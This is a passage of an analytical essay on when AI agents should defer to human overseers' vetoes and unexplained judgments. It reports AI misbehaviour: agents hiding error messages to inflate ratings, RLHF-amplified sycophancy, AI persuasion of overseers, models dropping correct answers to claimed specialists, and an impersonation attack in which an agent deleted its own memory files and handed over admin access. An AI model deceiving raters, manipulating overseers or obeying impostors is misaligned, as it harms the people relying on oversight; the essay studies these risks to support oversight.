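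Sometimes the agent knows about a danger that the overseer can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. If the rack is sound, the grab is worth 430 on average. But the robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. In that case, the grab has a 70% chance of toppling the stack (valued at −1,000) and a 20% chance of dropping the item (−700), for an average of −840. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab and would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%.

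The robot can ask her to review the plan, at a cost of 100. If she treats the request as routine, she still believes the risk is 30% and approves, so the request achieves nothing. A robot that foresees this won't ask, and the stack will probably fall. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request is enough reason for her to stop the grab. The robot sees only a 50% chance that her priorities would make her stop it. Asking is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 when there is a hazard, or 96 averaged over sound and damaged racks.

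Tong shows that an operator who starts out ignoring requests can learn over repeated rounds to take them seriously. An agent can also teach her to stop taking them seriously. If it asks the engineer to approve every small step of every migration, she'll learn to click "yes", and its one important request will look like all the others.

### An argument that does not need the overseer to be right

In most of these models the AI wants what is good for the human, and the only question is who knows more about how to achieve it. With a real agent, people can't be sure that it wants this. Another argument for stopping begins with that doubt:

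1. The agent's estimate that it is right comes from its own reasoning.
2. A fault in its goals or reasoning may distort that estimate too, so a faulty agent can be just as confident as a sound one.
3. Overseers can't reliably tell the two apart before the agent acts.
4. Stopping a sound agent by mistake usually does much less harm than failing to stop a faulty one.
5. An agent should therefore stop when a legitimate overseer tells it to, whether or not it expects to be right.

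Suppose a company's overseers veto 1,000 plans that its AI agents are certain are safe. In 990 cases the agent is right, and the veto wastes 1 unit. In the other ten, a fault has made a disastrous plan look safe to the agent, and going ahead would lose 500 units. If the agents obey every veto, the company loses 990 units. If they always go ahead, it loses 5,000. Telling agents to disobey only when they are certain wouldn't help, because they are certain in all 1,000 cases. The agents should therefore obey, even though 99% of the vetoes are mistaken.

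Whether the company should stop the agents depends on the numbers. If each disaster lost only 20 units, going ahead would lose 200 in total, and the company should let the agents continue. But somebody other than the agent has to estimate how many agents are faulty. A sound agent could allow for the chance that it is faulty, but a faulty one might get that calculation wrong too. This is why Carey wants a way to stop the AI that works when every other assurance has failed, including the assurance that the AI interprets orders properly.

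The argument requires less of the engineer than the calculation with likelihood ratios does, but she still needs some ability to tell faulty agents from sound ones. If she chose her vetoes at random, she would stop both at the same rate, and obeying her would make sense only if the company would be better off not running the agents at all.

The third premise is plausible for current models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. A faulty agent could therefore pass the same tests as a sound one.

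The fourth premise is weaker, because stopping sometimes does serious damage. If the engineer says "stop" halfway through the migration, the agent can warn her that stopping there would leave the records split, and offer either to finish the current batch or to move everything back. It shouldn't decide for her that she would have wanted it to finish the migration.

### Lost value, bad orders and weak overseers

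Milli and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that always obeys a fallible person gives up value, and that a better agent gives up more. For most vetoes, though, the loss is a delay. The engineer can look again on Monday and let the migration run the following weekend. The company can also track the losses from her vetoes and limit her power to issue them if the losses are too large. By this argument, the agent should not impose that limit itself in the middle of a task, when its own judgment is in question.

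A more serious problem is that an agent that always obeys its overseer will do harm when told to. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, accept much of this. They propose training AI systems whose single overriding goal is to help a designated person guide, correct and control them. Such a system would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool, point out its own faults, ask for advice before doing anything irreversible, and shut down without protest. They suggest that the goal might reinforce itself, because a system that wants to be correctable has a reason to become more so. They have not yet tested this but set out a programme of experiments.

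In one of Potham and Harms's examples, a person tells the AI to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They count this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than the person's control over it. They also count it as a failure if the AI donates usable food that someone told it to throw away. They would rely on other protections against bad orders, such as vetting the people in charge, audits, and technical limits that no command can override.

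A narrower view is that an AI may object to an order or refuse to carry it out, but shouldn't undermine an attempt to stop the AI. This view assumes that obeying a veto is usually safer than acting on a permission. The agent could therefore refuse to wipe the old machines when the engineer has only a good feeling about it, but would still stop the migration when she says "don't". It could tell her it thinks she is wrong and show her the test results. But it couldn't continue under another name, rush to finish before she can act, or split the migration into steps too small to need her approval.

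This view still leaves some dangers, because some vetoes do harm and an agent has to know that the person giving one has the authority to do so.

Overseers may also become far less able than the agents they oversee. By the preemptionists' argument from track records, the engineer should then defer to the agent. Lange replies that this kind of trust is riskier with AI systems than with human experts. AI systems often show no sign of doubt when they are wrong, and people may assume that a system with a good record has already considered whatever is worrying them. People who always defer may also lose the skill to notice mistakes.

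A track record is also weak evidence about an agent's goals. An agent with goals the company didn't share might complete a thousand migrations perfectly because that was the best way to keep its access to the servers. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer to someone who knows only what it already knows, but their proof assumes that the AI and the human have the same goals. The engineer also doesn't have to plan a migration better than the agent to stop one, because she only has to keep the old machines running while somebody looks into it.

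The objection still has some force, because if agents became so capable that overseers couldn't understand anything they did, vetoes would be close to random. The company would in effect have to either trust the agents or not use them. Corrigibility doesn't itself check agents, but it gives people time to find better ways of doing so.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude. Its first core value is to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic hopes the core values will take precedence over its own subsidiary goals and policies and over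 what users want.

The constitution adopts something close to the narrower view. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to help with things it considers seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage or resist shutdown. The constitution grants that Claude might sometimes be right that defying its overseers would be good, and might even know it. But people don't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI they can trust anyway.

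OpenAI reaches a similar rule for a different reason. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously and should instead follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result. Its reason is respect for human autonomy, which would apply even to a model with no faults. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone.

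The Model Spec does not require obedience to every order. Its hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, forbid models from contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the chain of command. It also advises agents to avoid irreversible actions and bad surprises, and to weigh this caution against getting the task done quickly and well. An agent that followed this advice would hesitate to wipe the old machines and would readily accept a pause.

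Neither document guarantees that models will behave this way. OpenAI says its Spec is partly a target and its models don't yet fully follow it, in part because training can't cover every situation they will encounter.

The company therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to honour the engineer's veto. If she can also cut off its access to the servers, her veto will work even if the agent is convinced that she is wrong.

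## Judgments of value and taste, where no outcome settles the matter

A company can test an engineer's hunches about lost records because records either go missing or they don't. ExpertTest, likelihood ratios and the comparison of bail judges with a risk score all depend on observable outcomes of this kind. But if she objected to moving customers' records abroad without telling them, no later event would prove her right or wrong. Complaints would show only that customers were angry, and customers who never found out wouldn't complain even if the company had wronged them.

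For some judgments, the person's response partly determines the right answer. A disk is faulty whether or not the engineer senses it, but the right picture for her desk is more or less whichever one she likes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction between two kinds of game in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong because the rules define what counts as a goal. In a game of "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't be wrong. The engineer's veto over the migration is like a ruling in an ordinary game, while her choice of picture is close to scorer's discretion.

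An agent needs to know which kind of judgment it is dealing with, because different things would show each to be mistaken.

| Judgment | Example | What would make it mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about her own affairs | She rejects a message that the agent drafted to go out under her name, because it doesn't sound like her | Very little, apart from a misunderstanding or a later change of mind |
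| A professional standard | She rejects code that passes every test, because "we don't write it like that" | Her fellow professionals would accept the code |
| A moral claim about others | She says that moving the records without telling customers isn't right | Philosophers disagree, but her colleagues' approval of the move wouldn't be enough |

The agent has little reason to question her preference about the message. Her record of accuracy isn't relevant, and asking her to justify her preference could do harm. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to think first about why they liked or disliked each one. Those students tended to choose a different type of poster than the other students did, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice. They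 had probably based it on the reasons that were easiest to put into words.

### How much of a shared standard people can state

Professional standards are easier to study than personal preferences, because communities leave records of what they accept and reward. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues at Stanford University published a study of 317 million such judgments about 2.8 million texts. It has 42 tasks in seven fields, such as predicting whether a project accepted a piece of code, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many readers upvoted a story. For each task, the researchers compared three models:

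- A model that uses only checks a computer program can run, such as whether the code passes its tests.
- A model that also uses criteria stated in words, such as whether a proof has no hidden assumptions. A language model scores each text on these.
- A full model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, which can learn patterns that nobody has stated.

The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a text people preferred higher than one they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the model with stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of the preference that the full model could predict. The researchers call the remaining 43% an articulability gap.

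| Field | Share of predictable preference that stated criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Creative writing and peer review | 34–39% |
| Humour | About 15% for upvotes on jokes |
| Software | Up to 15% overall, but 8–28% in individual tasks |
| Mathematics | Up to 15% overall, but 8–26% in individual tasks |
| Law and journalism | Up to 15% |

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria such as misdirection explained most of what made jokes popular. Checks that a program can run did much worse than stated criteria, capturing only 13% of the predictable preference in some tasks and missing at least 20% even in mathematics.

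The gap also depends on who is judging. Stated criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prize-winning papers, 61% for accepted papers and 58% for the most-cited papers. Across tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). This fits Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person.

A full model might also predict preferences better by relying on cues unrelated to quality. Horror prompts, for example, might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, so a model could learn to favour the first person even if readers don't care about it. The researchers searched for such spurious cues by testing whether a feature reflected something outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it predicted preference only through its link with another feature. A language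 model then judged whether each remaining feature had anything to do with quality. To test the search, they planted false cues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the search found all of them. They then removed the naturally occurring spurious cues from the text or corrected for them. For story upvotes, the stated criteria still did not account for 34–43% of the predictable preference.

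Another possibility is that the researchers had missed some good criteria. They estimated how many remained with a method ecologists use to count fish. If nearly every fish in a new catch already has a tag, few untagged fish are left. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score for story upvotes from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. Better wording and better judges would have helped a little, but not enough to close the gap.

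The gap affects which texts a model picks. When people had chosen one item from a group, the full model picked the same item more often than the model with stated criteria did. The difference was 17 percentage points for the most cited papers and 7 for accepted answers to maths questions.

The researchers also examined what happens when a system selects texts by stated criteria alone. They had language models write many responses to the same prompts, then ranked the responses with both the full model and a model limited to the stated criteria. On average, the full model's top choice came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, but the criteria model's top choice came only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting by the full model therefore preserved more of what the criteria reward than selecting by the criteria preserved of the unstated qualities.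 For a story about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model favoured a scene with lots of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model favoured a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice. No people rated these texts, so both models could be wrong about what readers would like.

Spangher and colleagues have ruled out several other explanations for the gaps. This makes tacit knowledge a more plausible explanation but doesn't prove it, and they don't claim that it is the right one. Their method treats purely personal preference as noise, so it can't show whether the engineer has good taste when she disagrees with everyone else.

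An agent that judges code by a written style guide will probably miss some of what a human reviewer objects to, and a longer guide may not help much. In one reported case, food-safety inspectors applied the same written rules to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. They came to agree more by reviewing one another's work, not by getting more rules. One model learned part of an unstated standard from past choices, without an explanation. An agent could learn the same way from a record of code the team has accepted and rejected, although it would also learn any bias in those choices.

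### Judging research proposals

Current models seem poor at some professional judgments that experts can make. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It used human judgment as the standard because, for much of this research, nobody can yet check whether it reduces the risks from future systems.

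Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model. Each proposal went to four people, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. When only one of these conditions was met, agreement was not clearly above chance.

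Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Being newer evidently didn't help, since the rest included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

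The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to, so not all of their errors were failures of taste. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 got 69% on the pairs written for different questions.

The human figure also has limits, since it comes from pairs selected because somebody had a clear preference, and it measures agreement rather than accuracy. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers who had spent a year on the proposals might have agreed more, or disagreed for better reasons.

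Models do much better when experiments can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and human experts designed experiments to solve eight open-ended research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score. But the problems in *TasteVal* were chosen in advance, and models seem weaker at choosing problems themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The outcome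 in that comparison is what researchers chose to work on, which isn't necessarily what they should have chosen.

If an agent and an experienced overseer disagree about which research is worth doing, the agent has little reason to trust its own view over hers. It has more reason to trust its own view when they disagree about which experiment would answer a question, because someone can run the experiments and find out.

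### The case for listening to moral unease

The engineer says that moving the records feels wrong, but she can't say why. Her objection is about other people, so her own comfort can't settle it.

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that few people can fully explain what is so horrible about incest or eating human flesh, and that this doesn't make their horror suspect. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them.

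That concession is a problem for his view. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some of those who disapproved in 1958 presumably felt the repugnance that Kass describes, and it would have seemed just as wise to them. Kass also gave reasons against cloning, such as that it would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. People can assess those reasons without sharing his repugnance, but the engineer hasn't given any reasons.

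In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that emotion is part of a learning system that forms expectations about risks, benefits and other people's reactions, and corrects them when events turn out better or worse than expected. Moral intuitions can then draw on years of social experience that nobody could list. If the engineer has seen customers discover decisions that a company had hidden from them, her unease may reflect what she learned from their reactions.

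*Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) describes a well-known experiment in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Many seemed to learn to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why. But when Maia and McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions, people usually knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. People may be able to explain some apparently tacit judgments if they are asked better questions.

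Railton's account also suggests where moral intuition is likely to be poor, because it makes good intuition depend on feedback, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill do. People quickly learn when they have hurt or humiliated somebody in front of them, but they learn much less about how they affect strangers abroad or people not yet born. Feedback from other people also teaches someone what those people will tolerate, so a person who grew up among slave owners could have learned to feel at ease with slavery.

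### Dumbfounding and debunking

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In a 2000 experiment with Björklund and Murphy, he told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Both enjoy it and neither is harmed. Most students said it was wrong, and many gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the danger of inbreeding. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often dropped the reason but kept the verdict, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

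Haidt's study shows that a person's stated reasons may not be what produced their judgment, but the person may still have had a good reason. Railton suggests that the students may have been responding to the risk the couple took. Someone who plays Russian roulette and survives has still done something reckless. *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. Once those people and the ones with other reasons were excluded, hardly anyone counted as dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues (2017) did find some people who admitted having no reasons, so the effect may be real but less common than Haidt thought.

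An agent could easily repeat Haidt's mistake with the engineer. It might show her that the transfer is legal and the data will be secure, then conclude that she is being irrational because she still objects. But an agent can't make a real transfer harmless by saying so, as an experimenter can with a story, and she may not believe that it has thought of everything.

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene raise a different objection, that some intuitions have sources unrelated to what is right. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it and save the same number. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, Greene and colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like diverting the trolley. Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that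 humans evolved to recoil from violence at close quarters because, for most of their history, that was the only way to hurt anyone. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing someone was possible a million years ago, so we should discount the reluctance to push.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans are irrelevant to this argument. It relies on the claim that physical closeness doesn't matter morally, which we can only judge by intuition. The argument may also discredit too many beliefs, since evolution presumably also gave people the belief that pain is bad. Singer thinks that some moral judgments, such as that five deaths are worse than one, are more like insights of reason, and that the argument doesn't discredit them. His critics doubt that he can separate these judgments from the rest so neatly.

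Greene later made a more modest case that is more useful to an agent. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) compares moral emotions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions their designers had in mind. Genes, culture and personal experience can all shape good automatic responses, but Greene argues that it would take a miracle for these to handle a completely new problem well. He and Railton are fairly close on this point. An engineer's sense that the company is treating a customer unfairly deserves more weight than her sense that there is something wrong with copying an AI system a million times.

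Even a doubtful moral objection can be worth acting on if doing so does little harm. Telling customers about the transfer might delay it by a week, which is minor compared with the possible wrong of moving their records secretly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to permission. If the engineer says she feels fine about moving the records, the agent learns something about her, but she can't consent on the customers' behalf. The agent's own lack of unease is only weak further evidence that the move is acceptable, since it learned its moral responses largely from what people wrote and approved of.

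### What an AI system can still check

When no outcome can show whether a judgment is right, an agent can still check whether the judgment is stable. It could describe the same transfer in different words a few days later, or present the options in a different order. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people saw moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. If the engineer's objection depends on whether the agent calls the transfer "moving" or "exporting", it deserves less weight. Changing her mind after learning something new doesn't count against her in the same way. The agent should test its own judgments too, because reversing the order of two proposals in the research-proposal study changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

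Agreement is useful for some of these judgments and irrelevant to others. It doesn't matter whether anyone shares the engineer's taste in messages sent under her own name. If she says that a piece of code breaks the team's standards, the agent can show the code to several colleagues separately and see whether they object without prompting. Their agreement is good evidence, even if they all learned their standards in the same place, because the standard is whatever the team holds. Agreement among colleagues is much weaker evidence about the transfer of the records. Every engineer in the company might approve of it, but none of them is a customer, and the Gallup figures show how widely people can share a moral mistake. The agent would learn more by asking some of the customers, or someone whose job is to represent them.

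The most useful check is often whether a disagreement rests on a factual mistake. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions, had a language model sort the causes of disagreement, and found that much of what looked like a difference in taste was about facts that somebody could look up or test. In 32% of cases, one researcher had misread a proposal or didn't know about relevant earlier work, or both had found the proposal confusing. In another 23%, they disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Only 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

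Moral objections can contain factual claims too. In the early 1970s, Kass opposed in vitro fertilisation partly because he feared it would damage the children. Doctors could check that once the first children were born, and the great majority were healthy. Medical examinations could not answer his other objections, which were about what the procedure does to the meaning of parenthood.

The agent can therefore ask the engineer what she thinks will happen to the records and who will be able to read them. If she believes a foreign government will get access and the contract rules this out, showing her the contract may be enough. She might reply that governments don't always respect contracts, which would give the agent something else to investigate.

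## How deference to unexplained judgment can be exploited

If an engineer says that a backup is corrupt, someone can open it and check, which would expose a lie. If she says only "don't" or "go ahead", there is nothing to check, so an honest hunch sounds the same as a pretended one. An agent that accepts judgments without reasons has to rely on who is speaking and how reliable that person has been. Someone can exploit this by impersonating a trusted person, or by using their own good record to get a dishonest instruction accepted.

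A good track record protects the agent less than it seems to, because liars choose when to mislead. In the earlier example, the engineer reported a good feeling about 30% of safe actions and 3% of harmful ones, which was enough to justify wiping the old machines. If somebody forges her approval for one in ten harmful actions and no safe ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 10 to about 2.4. That is far too low to justify wiping the machines, even if most of the approvals the agent receives are genuine.

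### Impostors and claimed experts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email, chat accounts and control of their own computers, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. After an agent refused one researcher's requests, the researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the same conversation, the agent noticed that the account hadn't changed. But in a new private conversation, it had no record of the refusal and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. The attack took no technical skill, though a single case can't show how often it would work.

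Some outsiders can exploit deference just by sounding qualified. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. They then told the model that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. When they described that assistant as a specialist, accuracy fell in all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the other assistant was described as a specialist and 10.0% when it was anonymous.

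Disagreement also led models to correct some mistakes. The overall effect is

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·b − a·h

where

- *a* is the share of first answers that are correct.
- *b* is how often the model changes a wrong answer.
- *h* is how often it changes a correct one.

A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine correct answers for every wrong one, so it must be nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one to keep its accuracy from falling. In a version where the specialist gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% and changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones. Its accuracy fell by 0.918 × 27.7 − 0.082 × 70.0 ≈ 19.7 points.

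Models also responded to claims about the specialist's reliability that came with no evidence. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | "Specialist, but may be wrong" | "Specialist" | "Specialist with a good track record" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.2% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
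| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 7.4% | 8.2% |

Not all newer models are safer. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy when a specialist disagreed, while Claude Opus 4.8 changed almost no answers and lost no accuracy. But this test favors models that keep their answers, because the passage contains the correct answer and the specialist knows nothing beyond it. An agent that never changed its answers would also ignore the engineer, who may know something it doesn't.

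A false claim that a source has verified an answer may mislead AI systems more than a user's false claim to expertise. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of eight models switched to that answer on 45–88% of the questions they had answered correctly without the note. A user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same answer usually had less effect. They then looked in several open models for the patterns of activity that go with each kind of endorsement. In Qwen3.5, removing the "source" pattern cut agreement with false sources by 70 points and agreement with mistaken users by 17. Removing the "user" pattern cut agreement with false sources by 11 points and agreement with mistaken users by 42. Training an agent not to flatter people may therefore do little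 to stop it from trusting a ticket falsely marked "approved by the duty engineer".

A model could even follow such a ticket over the real engineer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models sided with the source more often. Persistence can also work. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), every model eventually endorsed or stopped rejecting claims it had firmly called false, typically within three to eight turns. The study was designed to find at least one line of argument that worked, so it doesn't show how often ordinary pressure would succeed.

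### Insiders who say "trust me"

Checking identity doesn't help when the real overseer is dishonest. Suppose the engineer wants the old machines wiped because they hold evidence that she copied customer data. If she had to give a reason, she would need to invent one, such as a shortage of storage, and a colleague could check it. If the AI accepts "Trust me, I've done this for twelve years", she doesn't have to give a reason that anyone could check. It is hard to know how often overseers do this, because a successful deception looks like an ordinary hunch.

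An insider who knows how the agent weighs her advice can also exaggerate just enough to get the estimate she wants. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants to steer someone's estimate towards a target. The person may also consult an AI assistant, whose answer the adviser can predict. The same mathematics applies to an engineer who advises an agent.

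Suppose the agent expects a migration to take two hours and gives the engineer's estimate the same weight as its own. The engineer wants the agent to plan for six hours, so that the company will cancel. She says ten, and the agent takes the average, which is six. If she knows the agent will also ask a colleague who will say two, and weigh all three figures equally, she says fourteen, and the average is still six. The second opinion gives no protection because she can allow for it. If the agent asks the colleague only half the time, at random, her best answer is about 11.2 hours. The agent then plans for 6.6 hours without the colleague and 5.1 hours with him, so she can no longer make it plan for exactly six.

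The model assumes that the agent never becomes suspicious, however high her figure. A real agent might ask how she arrived at fourteen hours, but it has less reason to ask if it has agreed to accept unexplained estimates.

### Working on the overseer's impressions

Someone who can't fool the agent may still influence the engineer. She often can't tell where a tacit judgment came from, so she may not notice that a false rumour or a slanted report produced it. After one alarming case, the weaker bail judges released fewer defendants for several shifts, and someone could try to cause the same reaction on purpose.

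AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing minds, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems shifted opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a children's charity.

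The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Systems limited to human typing speed and message length made about 12, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied.

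The participants were members of the public discussing politics, so an engineer who knows the servers well may be harder to sway. AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it didn't disappear. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But the engineer's approval only has to last until the agent has wiped the machines. Hackenburg and colleagues list AI auditors among the people a misaligned AI could try to persuade.

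Covert persuasion has been much weaker in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use as they liked. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

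The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. An overseer has to discuss the plan, so this obstacle disappears. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to favour it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. Eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income moved attitudes by 0.03 standard deviations. An assistant that summarises every plan for the engineer is in a similar position to the social media chatbot.

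### AI systems that learn what feels right

An AI system can learn to influence its overseer without anyone intending it to. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that get higher ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when the raters see only part of what the model does. In the paper's example, an AI agent that installs software can hide the error messages from a failed installation.

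Suppose a successful migration is again worth 1 unit and a failed one −20, and the engineer believes that 95% of migrations with a clean log succeeded. She would therefore rate a clean log at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 and a log that shows a failure at −20. After a failed migration, an agent trained on her ratings can gain 19.95 units by hiding the error, even though the records are still lost.

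Lang and colleagues prove that when training of this kind fails to produce the best behaviour, the agent makes its work look better than it is (deceptive inflation), accepts a real loss to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both. Theoretical work cited by Garber and colleagues suggests that even an AI that shares a person's goals can have reasons to tamper with what the person sees.

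The best-known experiment on this kind of exploitation is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after a model was trained on human feedback, people with a few minutes to check each answer wrongly approved more of them. The rate of wrong approvals rose by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the model rating the answers had never seen the stories, and that the model answering the questions usually saw too little of them to find the answer. When they gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates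 an incentive to mislead.

Training can amplify raters' mild preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing receives 1 more unit of reward than correcting the user. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) casts doubt on whether more ratings could ever solve the problem, because asking which answer is better always leaves raters free to reward agreement.

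A model can also get higher ratings while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave top marks to more than 80% of its answers, but it also used more empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers.

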